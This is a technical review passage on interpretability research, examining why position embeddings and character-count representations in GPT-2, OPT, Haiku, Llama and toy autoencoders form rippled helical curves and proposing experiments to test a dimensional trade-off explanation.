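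The evidence is mixed. The helices in five GPT-2 models trained by Stanford researchers have more loops than those in OpenAI's four. But in Song and Zhong's averages for GPT-2, waves with at most one and a half cycles account for 95.4 percent of the squared strength of the similarity matrix. Squaring exaggerates the strongest waves, and averages over shorter texts would contain fewer turns, so this figure doesn't rule out a helix with several loops. Counting the turns over all 1,024 positions would show whether the helix has several loops.

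The Stanford models have more loops than OpenAI's despite having the same design and context length, so under the trade-off explanation, something other than the range of positions must account for the difference. Width is an unlikely cause because OpenAI's models come in four sizes and all have fewer loops. The training data differed, and the training procedure may have differed too. The prediction that codes with more loops need more dimensions does hold, since three components capture less of the variance in Stanford's models than in OpenAI's.

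Song and Zhong also prove that smoothness is enough to produce slow waves and low dimensionality. If the similarity matrix has bounded differences of order *m*, the error from keeping only its *k* slowest waves is at most proportional to 1/*k*ᵐ. The theorem doesn't explain why the matrix is smooth, and the reason seems to depend on the task. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers, the ten slowest waves explained only about half of the squared strength, compared with more than 99 percent in GPT-2. In a sum, neighboring positions can have different roles, such as the last digit of one number and the plus sign. The trade-off explanation assumes that neighbors should resemble each other, so it doesn't apply to such tasks.

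### How much resolution does GPT-2 need?

A follow-up to the helix post tested how finely GPT-2 small uses its position table. It replaced the vectors in each group of 5, 10 or 20 consecutive positions with their average, so the table no longer distinguished positions within a group. GPT-2 still copied strings from its prompt almost as well as before. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100 positions.

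This was surprising because copying relies on *previous-token heads*, attention heads that attend to the token one position back, and these kept working even when ten positions in a row had the same vector. GPT-2 also gets information about position from the fact that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Early layers use this to build a finer position code. When the test averaged that code in groups of ten just before an early previous-token head, the head lost its previous-token attention pattern.

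The table therefore seems to need a resolution of only 20 to 50 positions out of 1,024. This fits the prediction that a coarse code should need few dimensions, but it weakens the argument that the curve has to wind to keep *adjacent* positions apart. But the test used only a few prompts and attention patterns. Measuring the loss on ordinary text for each group size would give a more reliable estimate of the resolution needed.

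How the early previous-token heads work doesn't favor a helix either. They give higher scores to positions further along the curve, and the causal mask removes every token after the current one. They also give the current token a lower score, so the previous token scores highest. A head needs only a direction in which position increases locally to do this, and a straight line provides one everywhere.

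### Why the vectors have nearly the same length

The best argument against a straight line comes from normalization. Gibson plots the lengths of the position vectors in three sizes of GPT-2 and finds only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. Kamoda and colleagues find that the variance of each vector's entries, which normalization uses to set the scale, is constant across positions except the first and last.

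To see why this could be useful, let **e** be a token's vector and **p** the vector for its position. GPT-2 adds them and then, before the first attention layer, divides the sum by its length. Since **e** and **p** are almost at right angles, that length is approximately

√(|**e**|² + |**p**|²)

If |**p**| is the same at every position, normalization shrinks a given word by the same factor wherever it occurs. On a straight scale that starts at the origin, |**p**| grows with position. If |**e**| is 1 and |**p**| runs from 0 to 3, the word's part of the normalized vector shrinks from 1 to 0.32 between the start and end of the text, so later layers would have to recognize the same word at very different strengths.

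This is a good reason for the curve to bend, but it doesn't explain why the curve winds around more than once. The vectors on a single arc also have constant length, and those on a short straight segment far from the origin nearly do. On an arc of 180 degrees, the most that a normalized straight line can cover, positions 50 apart would be separated by nearly 9 degrees and positions 20 apart by 3.5. GPT-2 appears to use the table coarsely, so that might be enough, depending on how much the token vectors interfere with reading the position. This interference is the noise in the trade-off formulas.

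Constant vector length also restricts the monotone component. In a helix of constant radius centered on the origin, the points at the two ends are further from the origin than those in the middle. If vector length varies by at most 10 percent in such a helix, the coordinate along the axis can account for only about 7 percent of the variance. A helix that narrows toward its ends can have a larger monotone component, because its points can stay on a sphere. So it would be useful to measure the helix's radius at each position, as well as the length of the vectors.

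### Which models have ringing?

Luo and Love compare position tables across many models. They compute the cosine similarity between every pair of position vectors and average it over all pairs with the same gap. They don't use PCA, so any ringing they find isn't a PCA artifact.

| Models | Parameters | Similarity as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all sizes | strong, smooth oscillation |
| Galactica, trained on academic papers | 125 million, 1.3 billion | oscillation |
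| Galactica | 6.7 billion | close to a simple decline |
| OPT, trained on general text | 350 million | oscillation similar to GPT-2's |
| OPT | 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion | no clear periodic pattern |
| CodeParrot, a GPT-2 design trained on Python code | 110 million | oscillation that differs from GPT-2's |
| CodeParrot | 1.5 billion | unlike the small CodeParrot or GPT-2 of the same size |
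| GPT-2 retrained on neuroscience articles | 124 million | weak decline up to 450 tokens, a dip below zero and a return to zero |

The Galactica results only partly test the trade-off explanation. They seem to fit it, since a larger model has more dimensions and so should truncate its code less. But added dimensions should at first move the ringing to smaller gaps while barely weakening it, so the peaks and troughs should move closer together with size well before the ringing disappears. Luo and Love report that the peaks and troughs don't line up across model sizes, but not whether they are closer together in larger models.

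GPT-2's position embeddings ring at every model size, up to 1.5 billion parameters. This is compatible with the trade-off if even the largest model, GPT-2 XL, has too few dimensions available for position. There is weak evidence that GPT-2 XL spreads its code over more dimensions, since it is the only one of the nine GPT-2 models without a clear helix in its first three components. A code with more dimensions would look less like a helix in a three-dimensional plot and could still ring.

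OPT is the main problem for the trade-off explanation. The smallest OPT model has the same width as GPT-2 small, 768, but its table has to cover 2,048 positions instead of 1,024, so it should be under more pressure. Yet it shows no clear ringing. Model size doesn't explain the difference between families either, because Galactica rings at 1.3 billion parameters and OPT doesn't. The trade-off explanation could still be right if OPT's kernel is broad, since truncating a broad kernel produces hardly any ringing. But someone would have to measure that kernel, because otherwise the explanation would fit any result.

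Training data also matters. CodeParrot and GPT-2 have the same design, and their small versions are close in size, but their oscillations differ. Luo and Love doubt that the oscillations copy a hierarchy in the text, such as sentences within paragraphs, because that should put the peaks at the same gaps in different models.

The retrained GPT-2 models further weaken a simple account based on word order. Luo and Love trained one on normal text, one on reversed text and one on text with its tokens permuted. They describe the same weak decline and dip for all three. If relationships between neighboring words were responsible for the curve, permuting the tokens should have changed it a great deal. In all three conditions, each position can attend to one more earlier token than the position before it, which could make neighboring position vectors similar whatever the text contains.

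Other versions of the data-statistics explanation remain possible. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, for example, ringing could come from statistics that rise and fall with the gap between positions. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) instead derives ideal distances between position vectors from how the mix of words differs between positions. In a pretrained BERT model, the actual distances correlated only weakly with the ideal ones (0.168). This was a fairly weak test, because Cirrincione took the word statistics from short sentences in a sentiment dataset rather than from BERT's original training text.

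Luo and Love suggest that oscillations might help a model distinguish positions, especially distant ones. This is plausible for ripples, which lengthen the curve, but not for the rebounds in similarity, which bring some distant positions closer together. In the trade-off explanation, ringing is a drawback of using few dimensions. Luo and Love also suggest that the strong oscillations in GPT-2 and OPT-350M may be a training artifact.

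### Why is OPT-350M different?

OPT-350M differs from the other OPT models in architecture as well as size. In vLLM, a library for running language models, the OPT code applies layer normalization *after* attention in the 350M model and before attention in the other sizes. A second difference, listed in Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json*, is that the model's token vectors have only 512 dimensions, while its activation vectors have 1,024. A linear map converts the token vectors to 1,024 dimensions, and the model then adds position vectors, which have 1,024 dimensions from the start.

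Because of these differences, OPT-350M can't be used as evidence about how size affects ringing. The other OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters show no clear ringing, so there is no trend with size to explain.

The second difference counts against the trade-off explanation. A linear map from 512 dimensions can fill at most 512 of the 1,024, which leaves at least half of them free of token vectors. Position vectors could use those dimensions without interfering with any token. If ringing comes from competition with token vectors for dimensions, OPT-350M should ring less than the other OPT models, but it is the only one that clearly rings. Later layers can write to the free dimensions, so they don't remain available only to position, but at the input there is less competition than in the other OPT models.

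The order of normalization is harder to interpret. In OPT-350M, the first attention layer reads the sum of the token and position vectors before any normalization, so the argument for position vectors of constant length doesn't apply there. It does apply to later steps, because the model repeatedly normalizes the residual stream itself. Normalizing after attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for ringing. GPT-2 normalizes before attention and rings, while BERT normalizes after it and has no clear long-range pattern in its position similarities. However, BERT also differs in being trained to fill in gaps using the words on both sides. Training two copies of OPT-350M, each with only one of the two changes, would show whether either change causes the ringing.

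### Reading position with a weighted sum

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, used linear regression to predict position numbers from position vectors for the first 512 positions of each model. On positions left out of the fit, the average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa (a later version of BERT) and 34.14 for BERT. Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128.

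Position is therefore very easy to read linearly from GPT-2's embeddings, but the monotone component could still be small. The regression had 768 weights and was fitted to only about 410 positions, so it could use tiny components of the vectors. A half-cycle cosine alone would give a typical error of about 18 positions, so the regression must also have used faster waves or other small components.

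Wang and Chen's regression recovered position with zero error from the original transformer's fixed sine and cosine encoding. The slowest sine wave is useful for this because it is almost perfectly straight over 512 positions, but it rises only from 0 to about 0.05, while the fast waves swing between −1 and 1. The regression can use the slow wave because the encoding table contains no noise. In a running model, the token vectors would make it much harder to read.

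Better evidence that GPT-2 uses a linear readout comes from Kamoda and colleagues, who split the attention scores in the first layer of GPT-2 small into separate terms. One term depends only on the earlier token's position. It is a weighted sum of the entries in that token's position vector, and it rises steadily across almost the whole range of positions. Another term compares the two tokens' position vectors and oscillates. Both terms favor nearby tokens. When they added the two terms and applied softmax, which converts scores into attention weights, the weights concentrated on nearby tokens and the oscillation almost vanished.

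So the trade-off explanation correctly includes linear readout as a pressure on GPT-2's position code. We don't yet know how much of the code's variance this pressure accounts for. The steady term's size depends on the attention head's weights as well as the position vectors, so a small monotone component in the vectors could strongly affect the scores.

### An experiment that could decide

Of the three predictions, low dimensionality has the best support, because most of the variance in GPT-2's position vectors lies in three components and is largely separate from the token vectors. The frequency prediction fails as a general rule about model size, since it implies that OPT-125M's position embeddings should ripple, and they don't. There is evidence that the monotone component is used, but no measurement of its size.

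Comparing existing models can't test the trade-off explanation much further, because they differ in data, context length, design and training. The missing measurement is how the number of ripples changes with model width alone. A researcher could train GPT-2-style models with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions on the same text, all with 1,024 positions, using several random seeds for each width. If the trade-off explanation is right, the wider models should have more turns, more principal components and an earlier first zero, as long as position still competes with other information for dimensions.

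Changing a model's width also affects everything else it can learn, so a second experiment should restrict only the position table. Multiplying a 1,024 × *d* table by a learned *d* × 768 matrix gives every position a full-width vector but confines all of them to *d* dimensions. If the mean is subtracted and the waves have equal strength, similarity should first reach zero at a gap of about 1,024/(*d* + 1), which is 256 positions for *d* = 3, 171 for *d* = 5 and 102 for *d* = 9. If the zeros stay in the same place as *d* changes, the limit on dimensions doesn't determine the ringing.

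## What happens in toy models when the number of dimensions is limited?

When dimensions are scarce, toy models usually place ordered values along a loop or curve, and adding dimensions makes the curve ripple faster, which agrees with the trade-off explanation. But when researchers increased the dimensions in one toy model from two to one per value, the curve had already broken up by the time there were half as many dimensions as values.

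The models differ in how much they learn. In the simplest one, researchers specify which values should be close together. In two others, a network learns from data that already contain this pattern. In the last, a transformer learns to count because the count helps it break lines. Ripples are better evidence for the explanation if nobody built the pattern in.

### Points that attract and repel

The simulation by Gurnee and colleagues involves no learning. It puts 100 points on a sphere in a space of three to eight dimensions. The points are ordered in a loop, with the last next to the first. Points that are close in the order attract each other, and all other pairs repel. Friction slows the points until they settle, and the simulation rescales every point to length 1 after each small time step.

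Outside the attracting neighborhood, two points at distance *r* repel each other with a force of 1/*r*², or 5/*r* if they are less than 0.2 apart. Inside it, the attraction is

(1 − (*d* − 1)/2) / *r*

where *d* is the number of steps between the points in the order. The researchers describe a neighborhood of six points on each side, but this formula gives no attraction at three steps and repulsion from four steps on. Either the formula contains a mistake or the real neighborhood was narrower than six.

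In six dimensions, the points settle into a rippled curve, and their similarity matrix has two rings. Gurnee and colleagues report that narrowing the neighborhood or adding dimensions makes the curve bend and ring more.

Adding dimensions can increase ringing even if a shortage of dimensions causes it. Eight dimensions are still very few for 100 points, and adding a few more only brings in faster waves, as with truncation. Ringing should fade only when the code has room for nearly all the waves in the desired pattern. If the desired similarity falls steadily to zero over six steps, those waves go up to about 16 cycles, which takes about 33 dimensions. Whether a model with more dimensions rings more or less than a smaller one therefore depends on how far both are from that point.

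In three dimensions, the points form a curve like the seam of a baseball. A simple formula for such a seam is

(*a* cos *t* + *b* cos 3*t*, *a* sin *t* − *b* sin 3*t*, 2√(*ab*) sin 2*t*)

with *a* + *b* = 1, which keeps every point on the sphere. If *a* is twice *b*, the waves with one and two cycles each have 44 percent of the variance and the wave with three cycles has 11 percent. The seam is about 1.8 times as long as a circle around the middle of the sphere, so neighbors are further apart. The cost is that some points half a loop apart are only 0.67 from each other, whereas on the circle they would be 2 apart.

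For three dimensions, the truncation argument instead predicts a plain circle with no ringing. The two models that Gurnee and colleagues offer for the same ripples therefore give different predictions in three dimensions. Truncation approximates a table of similarities, while the particles only push each other apart, which favors a longer curve. The researchers note that colors, dates and years in real models form similar seams, and Haiku's vectors for the rows and columns of tables do too. These cases look more like packing than like truncation to three dimensions. But a PCA plot shows only three components of what may be a larger code, so a truncated code with five or more dimensions could look the same.

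The seam is also why no linear map slides the simulated curves along themselves. Sliding a wave takes two dimensions for each frequency, so the seam's three frequencies would need six dimensions, but they have only three.

The points can get stuck in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement improves although a better one exists. This happens easily in three dimensions, because two strands of a curve on an ordinary sphere can't pass each other without crossing. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by widening the neighborhood until the points form a circle and then narrowing it again, or by letting the points settle in four dimensions first. Nobody does this for a network in training, so a real network could get stuck with a worse curve.

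Two of the trade-off explanation's predictions hold in this simulation. The curve ripples faster with more dimensions, and it rings more when the required resolution is finer. Both results were almost guaranteed, because the forces pull neighbors together and push everything else apart. The reported results are for a closed loop, so they can't show whether an open range produces a monotone component. That would be easy to test, because the same force law works on an open range if *d* no longer wraps around.

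### Compressing a circle of features

An *autoencoder* is a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Olah and Batson's toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), is an autoencoder of the form

**x̂** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**)

where **x** is the input, *W* is a matrix with one column for each input feature, **b** is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of *W* are the vectors that the network uses for the features, so they play the same role as the average vectors for character counts.

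The features sit at equal intervals around a circle. To make an example, the researchers pick a random angle θ and a strength *m*. The feature at angle φ then has the value

*x*(φ) = *m* cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ ≤ π/2, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network has to resolve the angle. Each example activates half of the circle at ℓ = 1 and a twentieth of it at ℓ = 0.1.

This formula determines how many waves the data contain. These are calculated values for examples of fixed strength:

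| Length scale ℓ | Share of the circle active at once | Variance in the one-cycle wave | Fastest wave needed for 90% of the variance | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 2 cycles | 4 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 3 cycles | 6 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 17% | 8 cycles | 16 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 8% | 16 cycles | 32 |

A purely linear autoencoder with too few dimensions would keep the slowest waves and discard the rest, just as truncation does. Finer resolution would then increase both the loss and the ringing.

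With the ReLU, the network can also let one feature weakly activate others and use a negative offset to erase the false activations. Olah and Batson wanted to know why vision models often represent the orientation of a curve with about ten neurons, each for its own range of angles, when a sine and a cosine would be enough. In the toy model, emergent discretization means the network treats the circle as separate units instead of a continuous range.

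This result fits the trade-off explanation only loosely. A network that needs fine resolution does change its code, but Olah and Batson describe the change in terms of discrete units and give no ripple frequencies. They also asked readers to treat the notes as preliminary, and they warn that the finest discretization may be a failure of optimization. A researcher could test this by training at a large length scale and shrinking it gradually, as Gurnee and colleagues do with their particles. If this gave a smoother code with a lower loss, the finest discrete units would be an artifact of optimization.

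### Correlated features

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder while varying *m*, here the number of dimensions. Their first dataset has 12 features, one for each month. For each example, they pick a month, blur it slightly, and turn each feature on or off at random, with features for nearby months more likely to be on. With the listed default settings, the chosen month is on about 95 percent of the time, the months next to it 91 percent, those two away 62 percent, those three away 12 percent, and the opposite month almost never.

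Features that occur together can help reconstruct each other. The network's estimate of feature *i*, before the offset and the ReLU, is

|**w**ᵢ|² *f*ᵢ + Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) *f*ⱼ

where *f*ᵢ is the feature's value, **w**ᵢ is its vector and the sum covers all the other features. Earlier work on toy models treated this sum as interference that the network has to suppress. Prieto and colleagues point out that it can also supply what is missing. Suppose the 12 months lie on a perfect circle in two dimensions and the data vary only along those dimensions. Each squared length |**w**ᵢ|² is then 1/6, so a month provides only a sixth of its own reconstruction. The other months provide the remaining five sixths.

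The best linear solution of this sort uses the *m* strongest principal components of the data. For the months, these start with the one-cycle wave because the correlations go around a circle. With the default settings, the one-cycle wave accounts for a calculated 65 percent of the variance and the two-cycle wave for 12 percent. Most of the rest comes from features turning on and off at random. A network with two dimensions should therefore form a circle, and one with four should add a two-cycle ripple.

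Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favors the same solution. If the network reconstructs *d* features by projecting them onto *m* dimensions, the squares of its weights add up to *m*. If it instead gives each feature a vector of length 1 and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, the squares add up to about *d*. For 12 months in two dimensions, the totals are 2 and 12.

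In the experiments, the autoencoder with a ReLU matched the linear one up to five dimensions. From six dimensions on, it arranged the months in opposite pairs instead of a circle, so that activating one month gave its partner a negative value, which the ReLU set to zero. At 12 dimensions, every month had its own direction and no circular structure remained.

The switch at six dimensions matters for the trade-off explanation because ripple frequency increases with the number of dimensions only while the network uses the linear solution. If each month's partner is the one six months away, all other pairs are at right angles, and the code consists of waves with one, three and five cycles at equal strength. Filling six dimensions from the slowest wave upward would give one, two and three cycles. The fastest wave is therefore faster than that rule predicts, but the code no longer keeps neighbors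 similar, and similarity doesn't ripple as the gap between months grows. It is 1 for a month with itself, 0 for gaps of one to five months, and −1 at six.

Character counts may not split into opposite pairs as the months do. Haiku represents 150 counts in about six dimensions, a ratio of dimensions to values far below the one at which the months split, so the toy model gives no reason to expect anything but a smooth curve. The toy model also suggests that a quantity with only a dozen values and plenty of dimensions, in a layer followed by a nonlinear operation, could form opposite pairs instead of a curve.

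Prieto and colleagues repeated the sweep with correlations that follow a figure of eight or a sphere. The linear and ReLU versions again agreed when they had two or three dimensions and differed when they had more.

### The same autoencoder on real text

The second dataset uses Wikipedia text. Each example lists which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of 20 text segments, such as lines or paragraphs. With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order, and the third principal component adds a ripple. A linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98.

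This network is better evidence than the simulated particles because nobody specified which months should be close. But it supports a combination of two explanations. The text supplies the circular pattern, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory, and the limit on dimensions makes the network use it. The limit matters more here than for word embeddings, which are trained to reproduce co-occurrences. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, and with enough dimensions it can do that without using the correlations.

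The experiments support this. Words form clear clusters by meaning with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but weight decay restores the clusters. This suggests that limiting vector length can have some of the same effects as limiting dimensions. If so, a compact curve in a large language model trained with weight decay is not enough to show that the model has run out of dimensions.

The researchers also compared the months with the Roman numerals from I to X. As the number of dimensions grew, the months approached right angles to one another first, while the numerals stayed in order for longer. The same width can therefore leave little room for one quantity and plenty for another. This complicates comparisons between models like OPT and GPT-2, because a model's width is a poor guide to how much room it has for representing position.

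The numerals I to X are an open range, so they could be used to test the prediction about the monotone component. Prieto and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions and measured how far they were from being orthogonal, but didn't report how much of the variance lies in a component that rises steadily from I to X. Their autoencoder has no later layer that uses the number, so any monotone component would have to come from the text or the limit on dimensions.

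Circles can also form without correlated inputs. In two further experiments, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on tasks in which each pair of inputs appears only once, so no two inputs are correlated. One network added whole numbers modulo 113, keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Its vectors contained circles because it computed with sines and cosines. The other network predicted the direction from one US city to another, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

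Prieto and colleagues call these *value-coding* features, because the network needs the value for a calculation. In the addition network, accuracy fell from 100 to 94 percent when they kept only the relevant directions, and to 3 percent when they removed only those directions. A character count is also an input to a calculation, since the model has to compare it with the line width. Its curve could therefore have waves because the comparison uses them, even if dimensions were plentiful.

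### A transformer that learns to break lines

The model closest to Haiku is a small transformer from Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at a 2026 workshop. It learns to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a single fixed line width. The training objective does not refer to the character count or require neighboring counts to have similar vectors.

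The model goes through a phase change, a short period of training in which it begins to predict line breaks accurately. An ordered curve for the character count appears at the same time, and Chaudhari finds that the curve's appearance is the main cause of the change.

Ablations indicate that the model uses the curve, so the curve is not just a by-product of smooth data. Early in training, removing the subspace that will hold the count has no effect. As the curve takes its final shape, removing the subspace increasingly raises the loss and makes the model less likely to predict line breaks. But the ablation removes the count along with its ripples, so it can't show whether a curve with fewer ripples would have worked as well.

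The ripples are also harder to explain in this task as something attention requires. With many possible line widths, a model has to slide one curve along another to compare the count with the width. With one fixed width, it only has to detect when the count gets close to a constant, and a value that rises steadily along a single direction could be enough for that. Fine resolution is useful mainly near the end of the line, where the model has to determine whether a word fits, so if the trade-off explanation is right, this model's curve should move fastest there. In Haiku, by contrast, the features get wider along the line.

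Chaudhari traces the phase change to *saddle escape*. A saddle is a point where the loss is nearly flat and falls in only a few directions. Training slows down there and speeds up once the weights start to move in one of those directions. The small transformer shows two signs of this escape. The changes to its attention weights are low-rank, meaning they are confined to a few directions, and the loss briefly curves downward along one direction.

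Chaudhari also varied the scale of the initial weights and found that smaller weights delayed the phase change. This fits the account, because weights near zero start close to a saddle. It also raises the possibility that the curve acquires its waves a few at a time, so a model stopped early would have fewer ripples than one trained longer. Running PCA on the curve at successive checkpoints would show whether this happens, and comparing the final curves across initial scales would help reveal any optimization artifact.

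These experiments show when the curve appears and when the model starts to depend on it. They vary only training time and initial scale, so they don't test how ripple frequency responds to the number of dimensions or how ringing responds to the required resolution. Because the character count is an open range, the curve could also be used to measure a monotone component in a model trained from scratch, a measurement that is still missing.

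### The missing sweep

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the number of dimensions and the required resolution separately in a trained transformer. The particle simulation varies both but involves no training. Prieto and colleagues vary the dimensions but not the resolution, although their recipe has a setting that sharpens or blurs the months. Olah and Batson vary the resolution.

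Experiments on full-size models can partly substitute for toy-model tests. When Todd and colleagues trained Llama's curve toward a helix, the result fit the target with an R² of 0.93. This shows that training can reshape such a curve, but not which shape a network would learn under a tighter limit on dimensions.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots the average activations at each character position in several layers of Gemma 3 4B. In the early layers, the averages form a line whose later positions are squeezed together. At layers 18 and 22, they form a smooth spiral, and by layer 26 the curve has extra grooves, which the researchers think may be faster waves. The residual stream is equally wide at every layer, so total width can't explain any added waves. The later layers may need finer resolution, or they may have more room for the count because the model no longer needs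 other information, but a plot of one model can't show which explanation is right.

A researcher could vary both the number of dimensions and the resolution in a small line-breaking transformer. They could limit the dimensions by forcing everything the attention heads write about the count through a matrix of rank *d*, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They could change the resolution by breaking each line at a random point within a few characters of the nominal width. The more random the break, the less the exact count helps the model's predictions, while the range of counts stays about the same.

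The trade-off explanation and the truncation argument predict different results for a model with many dimensions and a coarse task. Under truncation, the code uses every available dimension, so its fastest wave should depend on *d* however coarse the task is. If training instead balances resolution against the disadvantage of using more dimensions, the model should leave the extra dimensions unused once the count is precise enough.

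Random line breaks also change the text, so they might change the curve because of data statistics. It is therefore cleaner to compare models with different values of *d* and the same text. Adding noise to the residual stream during training is another way to make the count harder to resolve, and it leaves the text unchanged. Whether the trade-off explanation then predicts faster or slower ripples depends on whether the model kept its accuracy, which the line-break errors would show.

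## Do models depend on the ripples, or only on the order of the values?

Models depend on the few dimensions that hold the count, but nobody has tested whether they depend on the ripples in particular. Researchers have so far deleted, replaced or retrained the whole curve, which changes its slope and all its waves together. If a rippled code is the best compromise, deleting only the ripples should make the model worse at something, most likely at telling neighboring counts apart.

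### Deleting and replacing Haiku's count

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the count from Haiku by setting each activation's coordinates on the curve's top *k* principal components to zero at a single early layer. They compared this with deleting *k* random directions. Deleting the count components raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a newline.

Deletions like this can give misleading results, because a network may store other information in the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues are less concerned about this here because the count is active on so many tokens, which makes it harder for other information to share its directions. The small effect on other tokens supports their view.

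Their second experiment replaced the count instead. The prompt is wrapped at 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum." With its period, that word needs ten characters, so Haiku correctly predicts a newline. The researchers subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average vector for another count *c*:

**a** − **μ**₄₂ + **μ**_c

The experiment changed the encoded count at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count six lower so that the two were consistent. The newline prediction changed with the new count, even when the experiment altered only the part of the vector inside the six leading components.

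These six dimensions are therefore enough to control line breaking. But going from **μ**₄₂ to **μ**_c changes both the slope and the ripples, so a model that used only the slope could respond in the same way. Deleting components one after another, starting with the largest, doesn't separate their effects either. Deleting the first three removes most of the count, so then deleting the next three reveals little about what they normally contribute.

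Similar experiments on other models have the same limitation. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, then replaced the activations at the end of each string with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model usually predicted that a third string would end near the shorter length. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along a curve of activations match distances between the model's output distributions. So the output depends on the position along the curve, but that position determines both the slope and every wave.

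### Sliding one curve along another

Waves could also help a model compute with a number. This reason for using them is separate from resolution and linear readout. Haiku stores the line width *k* at newline tokens and compares the character count *i* with it by sliding one curve along the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the attention heads that make this comparison *boundary heads*.

In the residual stream, the two curves lie mostly in different directions. The cosine similarity between a probe vector for a count and one for a width never exceeds about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the similarity rises to almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost none of this pattern. The boundary head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width.

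For this to work at every width, one linear map has to take each value's vector to the vector for a value *s* higher. For a single wave, a rotation does this:

(cos ω*x*, sin ω*x*) → (cos ω(*x* + *s*), sin ω(*x* + *s*))

The angle of the rotation is ω*s* for every *x*. With several waves, the map rotates each sine and cosine pair by its own angle. The inner product between the shifted count and the width is then

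Σ *A*ⱼ² cos ωⱼ(*k* − *i* − *s*)

This depends only on *k* − *i*, the number of characters remaining, and it peaks when that number is *s*.

Few other curves allow this. If a matrix **M** takes every vector to the next one, the vector for *x* is **M** applied *x* times to the vector for 0. Applying the same matrix repeatedly can produce only waves, exponentials, polynomials and their products. If the vectors also have equal lengths, and there are many more values than dimensions, only waves and constants remain. The need to compare numbers therefore favors waves over the packed curves from the particle simulation. (A straight slope can slide too, if the code also has a constant coordinate, so a helix is possible.)

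This argument explains why the code has waves, but not why some of them are fast. A single wave that makes half a cycle over 150 characters gives a peak in the right place, but the peak is very broad. The calculated score is only 2 percent lower 10 characters away. With equally strong waves of one, two and three cycles over the same distance, it is 37 percent lower. An attention head can multiply a small difference by a large weight, but this also multiplies the noise. Resolution is therefore still needed to explain the fast waves.

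The fact that Haiku's curve slides is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an ordinary smooth curve on an open range can almost slide too. It can't slide exactly because its waves don't come in sine and cosine pairs. In a calculation with six such waves and a constant, the best linear map for a shift of five characters leaves 13 percent of the fastest wave's variance unexplained, and at most about 1 percent of any other's. A boundary head could probably use a curve that is smooth for unrelated reasons.

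One of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so a single head isn't enough to tell how many characters remain. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets. Each head's output lies almost on a line, and their sum is an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Deleting that curve, or swapping in the average for another number, has the same effect on newlines as it did in the experiments on the character count.

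The last step, deciding whether the next word fits, seems to need only the order of the values. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary gives a randomly chosen newline position a higher score than a randomly chosen other position 91 percent of the time. The curves bend only moderately here, for values from 1 to 15. A flat boundary works because both codes rise along some direction, and strong ripples would interfere with it. Haiku may therefore use ripples to calculate how much room is left, but only the order of the values to decide whether the next word fits.

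### Training Llama toward a helix

Todd and colleagues changed the shape of the curve in Llama-3.1-8B by training. They fitted three probes at layer 5, one for the count *v* and two for its cosine and sine with a period of 155 characters. The target for each count was the point

(cos(2π*v*/155), sin(2π*v*/155), *v*/155)

They rotated and scaled this helix to match the model's own averages, then trained the averages toward it. They also added a second term to the training loss to try to halve the scatter of individual tokens around their average. The helix makes slightly less than one turn over 150 characters, and its slope accounts for only a calculated 7 percent of its variance.

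Training changed only a small set of added weights in the first six layers, over 400 steps on text wrapped at 20 to 150 characters. The researchers then tested the model on 300 documents wrapped at widths up to 300 characters. In this test, the average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, as mentioned earlier. Training the same added weights on ordinary next-token prediction reduced the error to 4.6. Most of the gap between the two trained models came from prompts with few earlier lines. With five or more earlier lines, they differed by only about 0.4 characters.

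The helix was one of several targets that they compared. The last column of this table is calculated from their errors.

| Training target | Directions used | Error (characters) | Share of the helix's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.5 | – |
| The count itself, as a plain number | count probe | 7.9 | 90% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | count probe | 8.4 | 82% |
| Circle without a slope | cosine and sine probes | 8.2 | 85% |
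| The model's own averages, enlarged | all three probes | 9.0 | 73% |
| Helix | all three probes | 7.3 | 100% |
| Helix | three random directions | 10.6 | 47% |
| The model's own averages, enlarged | top three principal components | 9.6 | 63% |
| Helix | top three principal components | 13.2 | 5% |

Training on the count as a plain number, with no curve, gave 90 percent of the helix's improvement. Even a helix in random directions gave almost half, probably because the early layers have to compute an accurate count before they can place it anywhere. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a more accurate count, regardless of the shape that represents it.

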